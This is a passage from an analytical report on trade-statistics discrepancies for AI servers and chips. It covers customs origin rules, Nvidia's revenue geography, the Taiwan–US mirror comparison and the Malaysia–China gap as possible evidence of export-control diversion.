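CBP then considered the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which gives lower duties to goods that meet its own origin rules. The rack appeared to fail the ordinary rules because the work in Mexico left the trays' subheading, 8471.50, unchanged. But the US tariff also has a short list of goods that count as originating as long as they arrive from Mexico or Canada. The list includes "digital processing units" of 8471.50, and CBP decided that the rack qualified. The same trays would not qualify if they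 came directly from Taiwan.

Neither finding settles which country the import statistics should use. The US Census Bureau counts imports by country of origin, which seems to be Taiwan under the usual definition. An importer who claims USMCA treatment might still declare Mexico as the origin.

In a hypothetical case, the trays cost $3 million and the finished rack is worth $3.4 million. Taiwan records $3 million of exports to Mexico, and Mexico records $3.4 million of exports to the United States. If the importer declares Taiwanese origin, the United States records $3.4 million of imports from Taiwan, although Taiwan recorded no export to the United States. This could add to the measured gap between Taiwanese and US figures for AI hardware, and Mexico's recorded exports would have no matching US imports from Mexico.

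Servers that a Mexican factory builds from separate boards, processors and memory may have a different origin, because the factory does more to transform the parts. One ruling about racks therefore doesn't justify counting all US imports of Mexican-built servers as imports from Taiwan.

### Nvidia's Singapore revenue

A company can attribute revenue to a country that received few of the goods sold. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of its revenue, or 18 percent, to Singapore, according to Voronoi (2025). It assigned this revenue by the customers' billing locations. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices and that less than 2 percent of its revenue came from goods shipped there.

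Singapore's government gave an even lower figure. TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) reports that Tan See Leng, a trade minister, said products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

By Nvidia's upper limit, shipments to Singapore were worth less than about $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of the Singapore revenue came from products that went elsewhere. Someone who compared that revenue with Singapore's imports could mistake the difference for missing chips. If a server went from Taiwan to Texas on a Singapore invoice, Taiwan should have recorded an export to the United States, and Singapore should not have counted the server in its merchandise trade statistics.

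The explanation doesn't rule out diversion. Even 1 percent of that year's revenue was about $1.3 billion, enough to buy 52,000 H100s at $25,000 each. The two statements also don't show where the other products went.

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia switched from reporting revenue by billing location to reporting it by the location of its customers' headquarters. It said the new method better reflected the geography of its revenue, and it recalculated its figures for earlier years. The table compares the two methods for fiscal 2025.

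| Country | By billing location ($ billion) | By customer headquarters ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other countries | 7.9 | 4.4 |

In the second column, customers headquartered in Singapore must be included in the $4.4 billion for other countries. Even if all of that revenue was billed to Singapore, at least $19.3 billion of the Singapore total came from companies headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China.

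Counting revenue by headquarters instead of billing address raises China's figure by nearly $8 billion. The headquarters count is useful for thinking about US controls, which in some cases apply to Chinese-owned companies wherever they receive the chips. But the increase doesn't show that another $8 billion of chips entered China. A Chinese company could have used the chips in a data center abroad, or built them into products for customers in other countries. The revenue also includes products other than AI accelerators, such as gaming cards.

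The headquarters method has a similar weakness for Taiwan. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia recorded $42.3 billion of revenue from customers headquartered there, but it estimates that 76 percent of the data center portion was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Many of Nvidia's direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for someone else, so their headquarters may be in a different country from both the shipping address and the final owner.

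### Chips licensed for China, by way of the United States

In February 2026 the US government licensed small shipments of H200s to specific customers in China. Nvidia confirms that the required US inspection would make these chips subject to the 25 percent tariff. Because the chips enter the US on their way to China, the government can collect the charge as an import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may help explain why the government didn't impose the charge when the chips leave the US for China.

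An earlier arrangement was less formal. After the government licensed some H20 sales in August 2025, officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15 percent of the revenue, but they never published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under those licences.

If $10 million of H200 boards went through the United States to a known customer in China, the countries' records could look like this:

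- Taiwan would record $10 million of exports to China, because the exporter would know the final destination.
- The United States would record $10 million of imports from Taiwan.
- The United States would also record a re-export to China, worth $12.5 million if the seller added the whole tariff to the price.
- China would record an import from Taiwan, assuming that its customs service regarded the boards as Taiwanese.

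Adding Taiwan's and the United States' exports to China would count the same boards twice. Counting only US imports would include boards in the US stock even if they stayed only long enough to be inspected. The Census Bureau publishes exports of foreign goods separately from exports of US goods, which helps with the second problem, but a total for computer parts would still mix H200s with other boards.

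These records may barely exist so far. In its annual report, Nvidia said that it had earned nothing under the H200 licence and didn't know whether China would allow the imports. In August 2026, Nvidia forecast $108 billion of revenue for the following quarter and assumed that none of it would come from data center computing products in China. The forecast gives little reason to expect large licensed shipments, though some H200s may have arrived. A jump in US re-exports of computer parts to China during those months would need an explanation other than licensed H200s.

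### China's imports from China

China regularly records imports from itself. A factory in Shenzhen might export a server to Hong Kong, where a trader sells it to a buyer in Shanghai. When the server returns, Chinese customs records China as its country of origin. UN Comtrade explains that China treats Hong Kong as a trading partner because it is a separate customs territory, so the server's return still counts as an import.

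These returns made up 8 percent of China's imports in 2008, compared with 0.5 to 1.2 percent in several other countries with large re-imports, including France, Canada and Thailand. UN Comtrade attributes the difference mainly to Hong Kong's role in processing and distributing Chinese goods. The percentage is old, but these entries result from the ordinary application of the origin rule and are not, on their own, a sign of smuggling.

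They can still mislead someone counting AI hardware. If the Shenzhen server contains eight imported accelerators, China may have recorded the accelerators when they first arrived and again as part of the returning server. The analyst needs data on China's exports to Hong Kong to see that the server had left. Removing all imports from China would avoid this double count. But it could also remove a Chinese-made server that a company in Hong Kong had fitted with accelerators, if customs still treated the server as Chinese.

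The origin rule also makes China's recorded imports from Hong Kong a poor measure of what arrives through the city. They should include only goods made or substantially transformed in Hong Kong. A Taiwanese GPU board shipped from a Hong Kong warehouse should be counted as an import from Taiwan.

China uses the general trade system, so it counts imports when they enter a bonded warehouse, according to UN Comtrade, even if the owner hasn't cleared them for use in China. A recorded import could therefore be a board awaiting re-export.

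### Taiwan in UN data

UN Comtrade lists trade for Taiwan, the main exporter of AI servers, under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified" (code 490), not under Taiwan's name. This label covers both the trade that Taiwan reports and the trade that other countries report with Taiwan. UN Comtrade does not count Taiwan's trade as part of China's.

The label is political because the UN doesn't recognize Taiwan as a separate state and calls it a province of China. In May 2021 the UN's help page cited "political reasons" for not showing Taiwan's trade, according to the copy that xiaoshan1994 posted in *UN Comtrade Database*. Data for the category were then available only to international organizations. The current help page doesn't include that restriction and lists code 490 as both a reporter and a partner.

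In practice, nearly all the trade in this category is Taiwan's, though it could also include trade with other Asian territories that a country didn't identify. The World Bank's *Other Asia, nes Trade at a Glance* puts the category's 2024 exports at $474.6 billion, and Taiwan's finance ministry reported about $475 billion. The partner figures are more likely to include trade with other territories, because each reporting country decides what to put under an unspecified Asian partner.

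A more common problem is losing Taiwan when combining datasets. In *Data for Taiwan/Taipei from UN COMTRADE on WITS*, Bhatia-Panthaki (2011) asked why Taiwan had disappeared from a World Bank service that had included it a few months earlier. Its administrators replied that they had renamed it "Other Asia, nes" to follow UN guidelines.

Major sources still use different names for Taiwan. FRED, for example, publishes an IMF series as *Goods, Value of Exports for Taiwan Province of China* (2025). Matching by number can fail too, because Taiwan's standard international country code is 158 rather than 490. A program that drops unmatched countries could remove the largest source of AI servers without showing an error. An analyst might then see billions of dollars of US imports with no matching exports and suspect a reporting failure in Taiwan.

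Taiwan's Ministry of Finance publishes monthly figures under Taiwan's own name, so researchers don't have to depend on UN data. CEIC's *Taiwan, China Export*, a commercial copy of the ministry's data, shows exports of computers and their units, including re-exports, rising from $10.1 billion in February 2025 to $22.7 billion that November. Importing countries that follow the origin rule would count any re-exported foreign computers against the countries where they were made, so the series without re-exports usually matches their figures better.

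## A mirror comparison on a legal route: Taiwan and the United States

Shipping AI hardware from Taiwan to the United States is mostly lawful and lightly taxed, so traders on this route have little reason to hide what they send. Most of any disagreement between the two governments' records should therefore come from ordinary differences in how they record codes, values and partner countries. The size of that disagreement gives some idea of how large a mirror gap on another route has to be before it suggests that traders are hiding shipments.

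### The parts of a mirror gap

For one code, one period and one pair of countries, the gap is the importer's record minus the exporter's record:

Mirror gap = freight + timing + classification + partner attribution + error or concealment

Each part except freight can be positive or negative, so two large parts can cancel out.

| Part | What it consists of | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Freight | Transport and insurance that only the importer's figure includes | Compare the importer's CIF and customs values, where it publishes both |
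| Timing | Goods on the way when the period starts, minus goods on the way when it ends | Use export dates from import declarations, or shift one series by the journey time |
| Classification | Goods that only the importer puts under this code, minus goods that only the exporter puts there | Add together the codes that could cover the same goods |
| Partner attribution | Goods that only the importer counts against this partner, minus goods that only the exporter does, plus markups by middlemen | Use re-export data and third countries' records |
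| Error or concealment | Everything else | Subtract the other parts from the gap |

Nobody can measure the last part directly from trade statistics. It is what remains after subtracting the other four estimates, so any error in them changes it, and it can't distinguish a typing error from fraud.

If a journey takes L days and monthly exports are E, the timing part is roughly:

Timing = (L ÷ 30) × (E in the month before the period − E in the period's last month)

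When trade is growing, more goods are on the way at the end of the period than at the start, so the importer records less than the exporter.

Classification differences cancel out when all codes are added together, because goods missing from one code are recorded under another. Comparing total trade therefore avoids the problem, but it can't isolate AI hardware.

### Lessons from US–China trade

Economists have studied the gap between US and Chinese trade figures for decades. In 1991 the United States recorded $20.3 billion of imports from China, while China recorded $6.2 billion of exports to the United States. *Accounting for Discrepancies in Bilateral Trade* (Ferrantino and Wang, 2007) explains that most of the difference came from goods that passed through Hong Kong. China counted them as exports to Hong Kong, while the United States counted them as imports from China.

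Researchers dealt with this by comparing total US imports from China and Hong Kong with the total exports to the United States that the two places recorded. From 1978 to 1993, the remaining gap averaged 4.4 percent of the mean of the two totals, which freight could plausibly explain.

The correction no longer closed the gap by 2005. Ferrantino and Wang adjusted for Hong Kong, freight and differences in territory, but a new gap of $46 billion remained, about 18 percent of the US figure. Ferrantino, Liu and Wang found that Hong Kong's re-exports of Chinese goods fell from about 61 percent of US imports from China in 1995 to less than 12 percent in 2008. Much of the new gap came from goods that left Chinese ports directly or travelled through other countries.

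The two governments also tried to reconcile their figures. U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Second Phase Report on the Statistical Discrepancy of Merchandise Trade* (2012), written jointly with Chinese officials, breaks down the gap in China's exports to the United States. This is the result for 2010:

| Step | Effect on the gap ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Published gap | 81.65 |
| Remove foreign goods that China re-exported | +3.42 |
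| Remove US imports into Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands | −0.77 |
| Adjust for timing | +3.05 |
| Remove estimated markups by middlemen on direct shipments | −22.11 |
| Adjust for trade through Hong Kong | −20.47 |
| Adjust for trade through other places | −17.48 |
| Still unexplained | 27.30 |

Two of the corrections widened the gap, so an analyst who applied only the easiest ones could be left with a larger gap to explain. The largest correction, for markups, is an estimate based on assumptions about how middlemen price processed goods.

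Although the officials knew when shipments had left and whether they had gone through another country, they couldn't explain 9.1 percent of US imports in 2009 or 7.5 percent in 2010. They didn't treat the unexplained share as evidence of fraud, and said their adjustments didn't imply errors in either country's statistical system.

### Three codes in 2024

The US–China studies compared total trade, so differences in how the two countries classified goods did not affect the totals. A comparison of AI hardware has to use customs codes, and Ferrantino and Wang warn that countries are especially likely to classify new technologies differently. Their examples were fuel cells and machines that copy, print and fax.

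De Soyres and colleagues compare US imports from Taiwan with Taiwan's exports to the United States under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 for each month from January 2023 to July 2025. The Federal Reserve data file doesn't label the unit, but it must be billions of US dollars a month. The July 2025 entries add up to 12.92 for US imports and 13.28 for Taiwan's exports, and the accompanying text gives each total as roughly $13 billion.

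The monthly figures for 2024 add up as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Code | US imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's exports to the US | Mirror gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 (servers) | 15.93 | 15.91 | +0.02 |
| 8471.80 (other units) | 6.65 | 31.81 | −25.16 |
| 8473.30 (parts) | 24.98 | 6.76 | +18.22 |
| Total | 47.56 | 54.48 | −6.92 |

De Soyres and colleagues cite the Taiwan–US figures as an example of countries classifying the same product differently. They discuss only July 2025 and don't identify the products involved, so any more specific explanation of the figures is an inference.

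For servers, the two records agree almost perfectly over the year and rise and fall together. Between September and October 2024, US imports fell from $2.20 billion to $0.93 billion, while Taiwan's exports fell from $2.00 billion to $0.83 billion. Such sharp falls in the same month suggest that most servers arrived within days of leaving, as they would by air.

The near-perfect annual match is partly luck. From January to November, the United States recorded 6 percent more servers than Taiwan did. In December, Taiwan recorded $0.84 billion more than the United States, which made the annual totals nearly equal.

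Taiwanese and US figures for the other two codes differ by $25 billion and $18 billion, in opposite directions. This would happen if Taiwanese exporters declared accelerator cards and modules as units of a computer while US importers declared them as parts. US practice strongly favors the parts code, and the legal notes give an exporter in Taiwan good grounds for choosing the units code.

The monthly data make it less likely that two unrelated errors produced the opposite gaps. Between June and July 2024, Taiwan's exports under 8471.80 rose by $2.48 billion, from $1.93 billion to $4.41 billion. US imports under 8473.30 also rose by $2.48 billion, from $1.97 billion to $4.45 billion. The simplest explanation is that both countries recorded the same surge of boards under different codes.

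#### The missing $7 billion

If the classification explanation were complete, the gaps under the three codes would cancel out. Splitting the year shows that they did for eight months but not for the first four. These are the mirror gaps in billions of dollars:

| Code | January–April 2024 | May–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | +0.27 | −0.25 |
| 8471.80 | −10.42 | −14.74 |
| 8473.30 | +3.57 | +14.65 |
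| Total | −6.58 | −0.34 |

From January to April, about two-thirds of the dollars missing from the US record of "other units" have no counterpart in the US record of parts. Almost the whole annual gap arose in those four months, continuing a shortfall of $2.7 billion from November and December 2023. From May onwards, nearly every missing dollar has a counterpart in the parts record.

Freight would only raise the US figures, and shipping time explains little of the gap. Taiwan's exports under the three codes were $3.80 billion in December 2023 and $4.89 billion in December 2024. A one-week journey would therefore make US imports for 2024 only about $0.25 billion lower than Taiwan's exports, and a month at sea would make them $1.09 billion lower. Delayed goods would also have pushed US imports above Taiwan's exports later in the year, and this did not happen.

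That leaves several possibilities:

- US importers may have declared some of the boards under a fourth code, such as 8542.31 for processor chips.
- Some of the boards may have been foreign goods that Taiwan re-exported, which the United States would have counted against another country. Taiwan's figures have included such goods even from bonded warehouses and free ports since 2016, when it adopted the general trade system, according to Taiwan's Customs Administration.
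- Exporters may have named the United States as the destination for boards that went on to Mexico without entering US recorded trade.
- The two sides may have declared prices from different sales of the same boards.

Someone with the full US import data could test the first possibility. If it is correct, US imports from Taiwan under the fourth code should have been about $1.6 billion a month higher than usual from January to April 2024, then dropped back in May. Taiwan's separate figures for re-exports could help test the second possibility.

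### The server gap of mid-2025

The two countries' server figures stayed close through April 2025. From January to April, the United States recorded $5.97 billion and Taiwan $5.67 billion. The figures then diverged sharply. The table gives totals for May to July 2025, in billions of dollars.

| Code | US imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's exports to the US | Mirror gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 21.60 | 13.45 | +8.15 |
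| 8471.80 | 2.51 | 14.52 | −12.01 |
| 8473.30 | 9.99 | 7.00 | +2.99 |
| Total | 34.10 | 34.97 | −0.87 |

For servers alone, the United States reported $8 billion more in imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reported in exports to the United States. But when all three codes are combined, Taiwan's reported exports exceed US reported imports, and the gap is only 2.5 percent of Taiwan's exports.

#### Timing

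Timing cannot explain the server gap. The United States recorded $21.60 billion of servers from Taiwan in those three months, more than the $19.12 billion Taiwan exported to it from January through July. Even if every server exported since the start of January had arrived in May or later, the total would still have fallen short.

Companies might still have rushed shipments to avoid US tariffs, which could distort a monthly comparison. In *美國關稅政策與臺灣對美出口分析*, 葉宸驊 and 劉名寰 (2026) examined US imports from Taiwan during the first three quarters of 2025. They found clear stockpiling in traditional industries but little in information technology and electronics, which make up nearly 80 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States.

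#### Assembly in Mexico

Mexican assembly is a more plausible explanation. Mexican factories build server racks from Taiwanese trays. When US importers declare Taiwanese origin for those racks, US imports from Taiwan exceed Taiwan's recorded exports to the United States, as they did for servers in mid-2025.

The dates fit well. According to the Federal Reserve data, Mexico's imports under the three codes rose from $2.48 billion in April 2025 to $4.44 billion in May, just as the server gap opened. They totaled $12.05 billion from May to July, enough to supply $8 billion of racks if a large share went into them.

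The combined totals for all three codes don't fit this explanation well. Taiwan would have counted the trays as exports to Mexico under whatever code it used, so the US total should have been about $8 billion higher than Taiwan's, but it was $0.87 billion lower. For the explanation to hold, a separate shortfall of about $9 billion would have to offset the Mexican racks. Large unexplained shortfalls do occur, as in early 2024, but it would be a coincidence for two unrelated errors to be nearly the same size.

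Tariffs also gave importers a reason to declare Mexican origin. DIGITIMES, a technology news outlet, reported in April 2025 that newly announced US tariffs on servers from Taiwan could reach 32 percent, while servers from Mexico could enter duty-free under the regional trade agreement. Importers evidently declared Mexican origin for many machines, since US imports of computers and related units in 2025 were $89.9 billion from Mexico and $85.5 billion from Taiwan, according to Commerce Department figures in Opportimes (2026).

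One version of the Mexican explanation fits the pooled figures. Taiwanese exporters might have declared boards as exports to the United States, and truckers then carried them in transit to Mexican factories. The finished machines would have returned to the United States as servers of Taiwanese origin. Taiwan's exports of boards would then roughly offset the US imports of servers, though the US figure should be somewhat higher because the factories added other parts and labor. Mexico's import records, broken down by country of origin and route, could confirm this or rule it out.

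#### Different codes for the same machines

Reclassification is the simplest explanation for these figures. Taiwan recorded $12.01 billion more than the United States under 8471.80, but $11.14 billion less under the other two codes. The goods that Taiwan classified as other units mostly appeared in the US figures as parts in 2024, but seem to have appeared mainly as servers in mid-2025.

The reason may be that Nvidia had begun to sell racks in which each tray holds both CPUs and GPUs. US customs later classified such trays under 8471.50 in its ruling on the GB300. If US importers already used that code in 2025 while Taiwanese exporters kept declaring the trays as other units, the figures would look much as they do. Neither government has published an explanation, so this remains a guess.

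The pattern changed again in July 2025, when Taiwan's exports of parts under 8473.30 rose from $1.00 billion to $4.79 billion. US imports under that code fell slightly to $2.96 billion, so Taiwan's figure for parts exceeded the US figure for the first time in the series. Taiwan's server exports fell that month, but US server imports rose by $2.22 billion.

Because the codes keep changing, an analyst can't apply one year's correction to the next. Assuming that US and Taiwanese server figures matched one to one would have been reasonable in 2024, but in mid-2025 it would have understated US imports of servers from Taiwan by 38 percent.

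### Larger flows in 2026

The trade has grown quickly since the three-code series ended. US imports of all goods from Taiwan rose from $101.5 billion in January–July 2025 to $162.3 billion in the same months of 2026 (US Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). Taiwan's finance ministry put exports to the United States at $32.93 billion in October 2026, up 55.9 percent from a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*).

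These figures cover different months, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a mirror gap, but they do show how much money a small percentage now represents. The pooled gap for January–July 2025 was 3.4 percent of Taiwan's exports under the three codes. The same percentage of Taiwan's total exports to the United States in October 2026 would be $1.1 billion, or about 45,000 H100s at $25,000 each.

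Fast growth also makes monthly comparisons less reliable. US imports from Taiwan rose by $5.2 billion between June and July 2026. If Taiwan's exports rose by the same amount and goods took a week to arrive, that delay alone would make the US figure for July about $1.2 billion lower than Taiwan's.

Mexico's role has grown even faster. S&P Global (2026) reports that Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146 percent in the year to June 2026 and that 93.9 percent of its server exports went to the United States. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* describes Mexico as a larger supplier of AI servers to the US market than Taiwan. IELP Blog's *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026) discusses how much of the servers' value Mexican factories will eventually supply, which is still uncertain.

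Confusion between Taiwan and Mexico could therefore produce a much larger gap in 2026 than in 2025, especially now that US customs has ruled that one Mexican-assembled rack is Taiwanese for trade-remedy purposes. To check for this, an analyst can use the old Hong Kong method and compare combined US imports from Taiwan and Mexico with the two countries' combined exports to the United States. A rack that Mexico records as its own export and the United States records as an import from Taiwan then appears once on each side.

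This wouldn't account for goods that exporters send to a fourth country first, and it would also include ordinary servers and parts that Mexican factories make without Taiwanese accelerators.

### What pooling costs

Adding the three codes together removes most of the false gap on this route. In 2024, the absolute gaps under the individual codes summed to $43.4 billion, while the gap in the pooled total was $6.9 billion.

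But pooling the three codes also brings in unrelated goods. In the first four months of 2023, before server trade on the route first surged that July, the United States imported an average of $1.4 billion a month from Taiwan under these codes, presumably mostly ordinary equipment. If that trade stayed level, it made up more than a third of the pooled imports in 2024 but only about a ninth in July 2025. The unrelated goods distort the total little when AI hardware dominates a route, but on a route with few AI servers, ordinary computer parts could make up most of it.

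Pooling the codes can also hide smuggling. If a smuggler declares servers as computer parts when they leave a country and the buyer declares them as servers when they arrive, the two codes show opposite gaps, which cancel out in the pooled total. An honest disagreement about how to classify accelerator cards has the same effect. The separate codes are still worth keeping because their gaps can raise questions for customs officers, who can inspect the declarations.

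### How much disagreement is normal

The pooled gap between Taiwan and the United States depends heavily on the length of the period.

| Period | US record compared with Taiwan's |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.2 percent higher |
| 2024 | 12.7 percent lower |
| January–July 2025 | 3.4 percent lower |
| November 2023–April 2024, the worst six months | 37 percent lower |
| Median month | 20 percent higher or lower |
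| February 2023, the worst month | 64 percent higher |

The gap for 2023 is small because two larger gaps nearly cancel out. The United States recorded $3.2 billion more than Taiwan from January to September, then $2.9 billion less from October to December.

These percentages can serve as a rough noise level for other routes. After pooling, a gap of 20 percent in one month is not unusual. A gap under a single code means very little, since in 2024 the United States recorded 3.7 times as much trade in parts from Taiwan, by dollar value, as Taiwan did, apparently because the two classified the same goods differently. A pooled gap well above 13 percent that lasts a whole year would be harder to dismiss, although two full years and part of a third are a very small sample.

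The argument depends on the claim that few traders on this route have anything to hide. Low duties support this claim. The Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* reports that AI-related goods faced an effective US tariff of 4.5 percent in 2025, compared with 12.1 percent for other goods, and that exemptions covered about 69 percent of AI-related imports. Importers exempt from the duty had little to gain from declaring a false origin or price.

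But a smuggler in Taiwan could name the United States as the destination because it attracts no suspicion, then send the chips to China. Taiwan would record an export that the United States never recorded as an import. The unexplained shortfall fits this pattern, and it began in November 2023, when the United States tightened its chip controls. If some of it was diversion, the estimated noise level is too high, and anyone using it to judge other routes would dismiss real diversion as noise.

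The shortfall is probably too large for diversion to explain most of it. From November 2023 to April 2024, it was $9.3 billion, equal to about 370,000 H100s at the manufacturer's price. The largest case on Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling involves $2.5 billion of hardware. The shortfall could still include a few hundred million dollars of diverted chips, and no one could tell them from misclassified boards using only the two countries' totals.

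The noise level on the Taiwan–US route may also be too low to apply to other routes. Much of the hardware seems to fly directly from Taiwan to the United States, and both countries publish detailed statistics. A route through a trading hub adds resales, markups and uncertain destinations, which accounted for most of the US–China gap in 2010. Smaller flows tend to have larger percentage gaps. On the Taiwan–US route, the average monthly gap was 34 percent in the first half of 2023, when Taiwan's exports under the three codes were little more than $1 billion a month, but 6 percent from May to July 2025, when those exports were ten times as large. A country that imports $100 million of servers a month could show a 50 percent gap because of one late cargo or one disputed code.

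## A mirror gap as evidence of diversion: Malaysia and China

A mirror gap is better evidence of concealment when the trader at one end of a route has a reason to hide the goods and the trader at the other end doesn't. The economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei used this idea in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), which compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Hong Kong did not tax exports, so exporters had little reason to misreport them. Chinese importers owed tariffs and value-added tax, so they could save money by declaring less.

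Some of Hong Kong's exports were missing from China's import figures. That alone proved little, because freight, timing and classification create gaps on any route. More persuasively, the gap grew by about 3 percent for each additional percentage point of tax. If one product's tax was 10 points higher than another's, its ratio of recorded exports to recorded imports would be about a third higher. There is no obvious reason for ordinary statistical noise to follow tax rates. The gap was also larger when similar products carried lower taxes, which suggests that some importers declared goods under a lower-taxed code.

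On the suspected route from Malaysia to China, the exporter has the motive to hide shipments. US rules require a licence to re-export controlled chips to China, and since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China. If exporters hide shipments and importers declare them, the importing country should record more trade than the exporting country, the reverse of what Fisman and Wei found.

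### The $3.2 billion gap

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz calls the data "consistent with" smuggling, which is a weaker claim than proof.

China's figure is 6.3 times Malaysia's, and the simplest adjustments hardly reduce the gap:

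- Freight at 2 percent of the exported value would explain $12 million.
- Timing would explain it only if $3.2 billion of servers had been on their way when 2024 began, more than five times what Malaysia recorded over the next two years.
- Resale markups could matter more, since black-market prices run at up to twice the manufacturer's price. If every exporter declared the lower price and every importer the higher one, $0.6 billion would become $1.2 billion, and $2.6 billion would still be missing.

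To conclude that the rest consists of smuggled AI servers, an analyst has to accept five premises:

1. Chinese importers truthfully declare what arrives.
2. Both countries put the machines under the same code.
3. "From Malaysia" in China's statistics means that the goods were dispatched from Malaysia.
4. The machines are AI servers that need an export licence.
5. Malaysia's figure is low because exporters concealed the goods, and not because of how Malaysia counts transit or free-zone trade.

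If each of the five premises independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. The premises can also be partly true, in which case only part of the gap comes from smuggling.

### What Chinese importers have reason to declare

Some Chinese companies seem willing to put controlled hardware in official records. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports that Reuters found Chinese central bank records identifying up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that companies had used to raise financing. According to the article, much of it was at a Shanghai data center where Bloomberg had identified U.S.-restricted Nvidia chips using serial numbers in Chinese documents. Lenders presumably want proof that borrowers own the machines, and a proper import declaration helps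 provide it.

China's own policy may have led importers to start misdescribing Nvidia hardware on arrival in late 2025. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Beijing can approve imports selectively or make them conditional on purchases of Chinese alternatives.

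Hiding servers from Chinese customs would lower China's recorded imports, so it can't explain why China's figure is so much higher than Malaysia's. It would make the gap understate the smuggling. It also makes changes over time harder to read, because a smaller gap in late 2025 could mean either that fewer servers arrived or that importers hid more of them.

A different kind of false declaration could inflate China's figure. China limits how much money companies can send abroad, and some importers get around such limits by overstating what they pay for goods. If an importer paid a related company $400,000 for an $8,000 server, most of the recorded trade would be a disguised money transfer. Unit values wouldn't expose it, because an overpriced ordinary server looks like an AI server in the trade data. Nothing published suggests that this happened between Malaysia and China on a large scale,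 but the trade figures don't exclude it.

### Servers at one end, parts at the other

Honest disagreement about codes might explain a ratio as large as 6.3, since a similar gap appears on the mostly lawful route from Taiwan to the United States. In 2024 Taiwan recorded 4.8 times as much trade in "other units" (8471.80) as the United States did, apparently because the two countries classified the same boards differently. A comparison that covers only servers could have the same problem.

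Combining the server code with 8471.80 and 8473.30 would test whether Malaysian exporters used a different code. If most of the gap remains, the goods are missing from Malaysia's figures for all three codes, which is harder to explain innocently. If the gap disappears, the exporters did use a different code, though some may have done so to avoid inspection.

### What "from Malaysia" means

The origin rule is the most serious problem with treating the gap as evidence of diversion. China should count a Taiwanese server that a Malaysian company resells as an import from Taiwan, so honest declarations of such sales would make Malaysia's reported exports to China larger than China's reported imports from Malaysia, which is the opposite of the actual gap.

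Smuggled Taiwanese-made servers can therefore explain China's $3.8 billion only if importers declared Malaysia as the country of origin. Some may have done so by mistake, since the invoice and air waybill would both come from Malaysia. In those cases, China's figure counts the servers by the country that shipped them, as the smuggling inference requires.

Other servers may qualify as Malaysian under customs rules. China generally assigns origin to the last country where processing changed the goods' four-digit tariff heading. Assembling imported boards (84.73) into a computer (84.71) meets that test. Malaysia has server factories, and the servers they make could contain controlled chips, uncontrolled chips or no accelerators.

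The rule also means that the $0.6 billion and the $3.8 billion may not cover any of the same machines. Malaysia's $0.6 billion of exports could all be Taiwanese servers that China correctly recorded as imports from Taiwan. In that case, none of China's $3.8 billion would have a matching Malaysian export, and subtracting $0.6 billion from it would understate the missing trade.

Resale through Hong Kong can create the same gap without any false declaration by the Malaysian exporter. An exporter who sells to a Hong Kong dealer without knowing who the dealer's customers are should declare Hong Kong as the destination. If the dealer then sells the Malaysian-made servers to Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia has recorded an export to Hong Kong. Adding Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong to its exports to China would put a limit on how much of the gap this explains, as the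 same method did for US–China trade in the 1980s.

### Which servers they were

At $8,000 each, China's $3.2 billion of imports would amount to 400,000 ordinary servers. China is one of the world's largest makers of ordinary servers and has little reason to import that many from Malaysia. The imports were more likely expensive machines, and most very expensive servers contain accelerators.

Those accelerators could still have been legal. Between the H20's introduction in 2024 and the US licence requirement of April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, according to Epoch AI. If 18 percent of those imports had gone through Malaysia, their value would equal the entire gap. But exporters of legal H20 servers had no reason to conceal them from the US government, so the H20 could explain why China imported so much but not why Malaysia recorded so few exports.

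### Why Malaysia's exports could be low

Malaysia's chip controls cover export, transit and transshipment, including in free zones, as Popular AI explains. Its trade statistics leave out goods in transit, so a server transferred between planes at Kuala Lumpur can need a permit and still be absent from the export statistics, even if the carrier describes it accurately.

Transit alone shouldn't create a gap, because China would count such a server as Malaysian only if the importer also declared the wrong origin. That is possible, and it would create a gap without any false statement to Malaysian customs.

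The dates of the controls allow a better test. Malaysia introduced its permit on 14 July 2025, so it applied for only the last five and a half months of the two years. Before then, traders had less reason to mislead Malaysian officials. They might still have worried that US investigators, banks or suppliers would see the shipping records, because the US licence requirement applied throughout. If the permit was the main motive for concealment, the gap should have widened after July 2025. A gap that was just as wide in early 2024 would suggest that traders were concealing shipments because of US law, or that the two countries compile their statistics differently.

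Other products traded between Malaysia and China could serve as a control group. If China's recorded imports of monitors or keyboards are also six times Malaysia's recorded exports, the cause is probably the way one of the countries compiles its figures. If the records for those products agree and only the server records don't, concealment becomes much more likely. A single gap doesn't allow the comparison Fisman and Wei made, which showed that the gap was larger where the motive for concealment was stronger.

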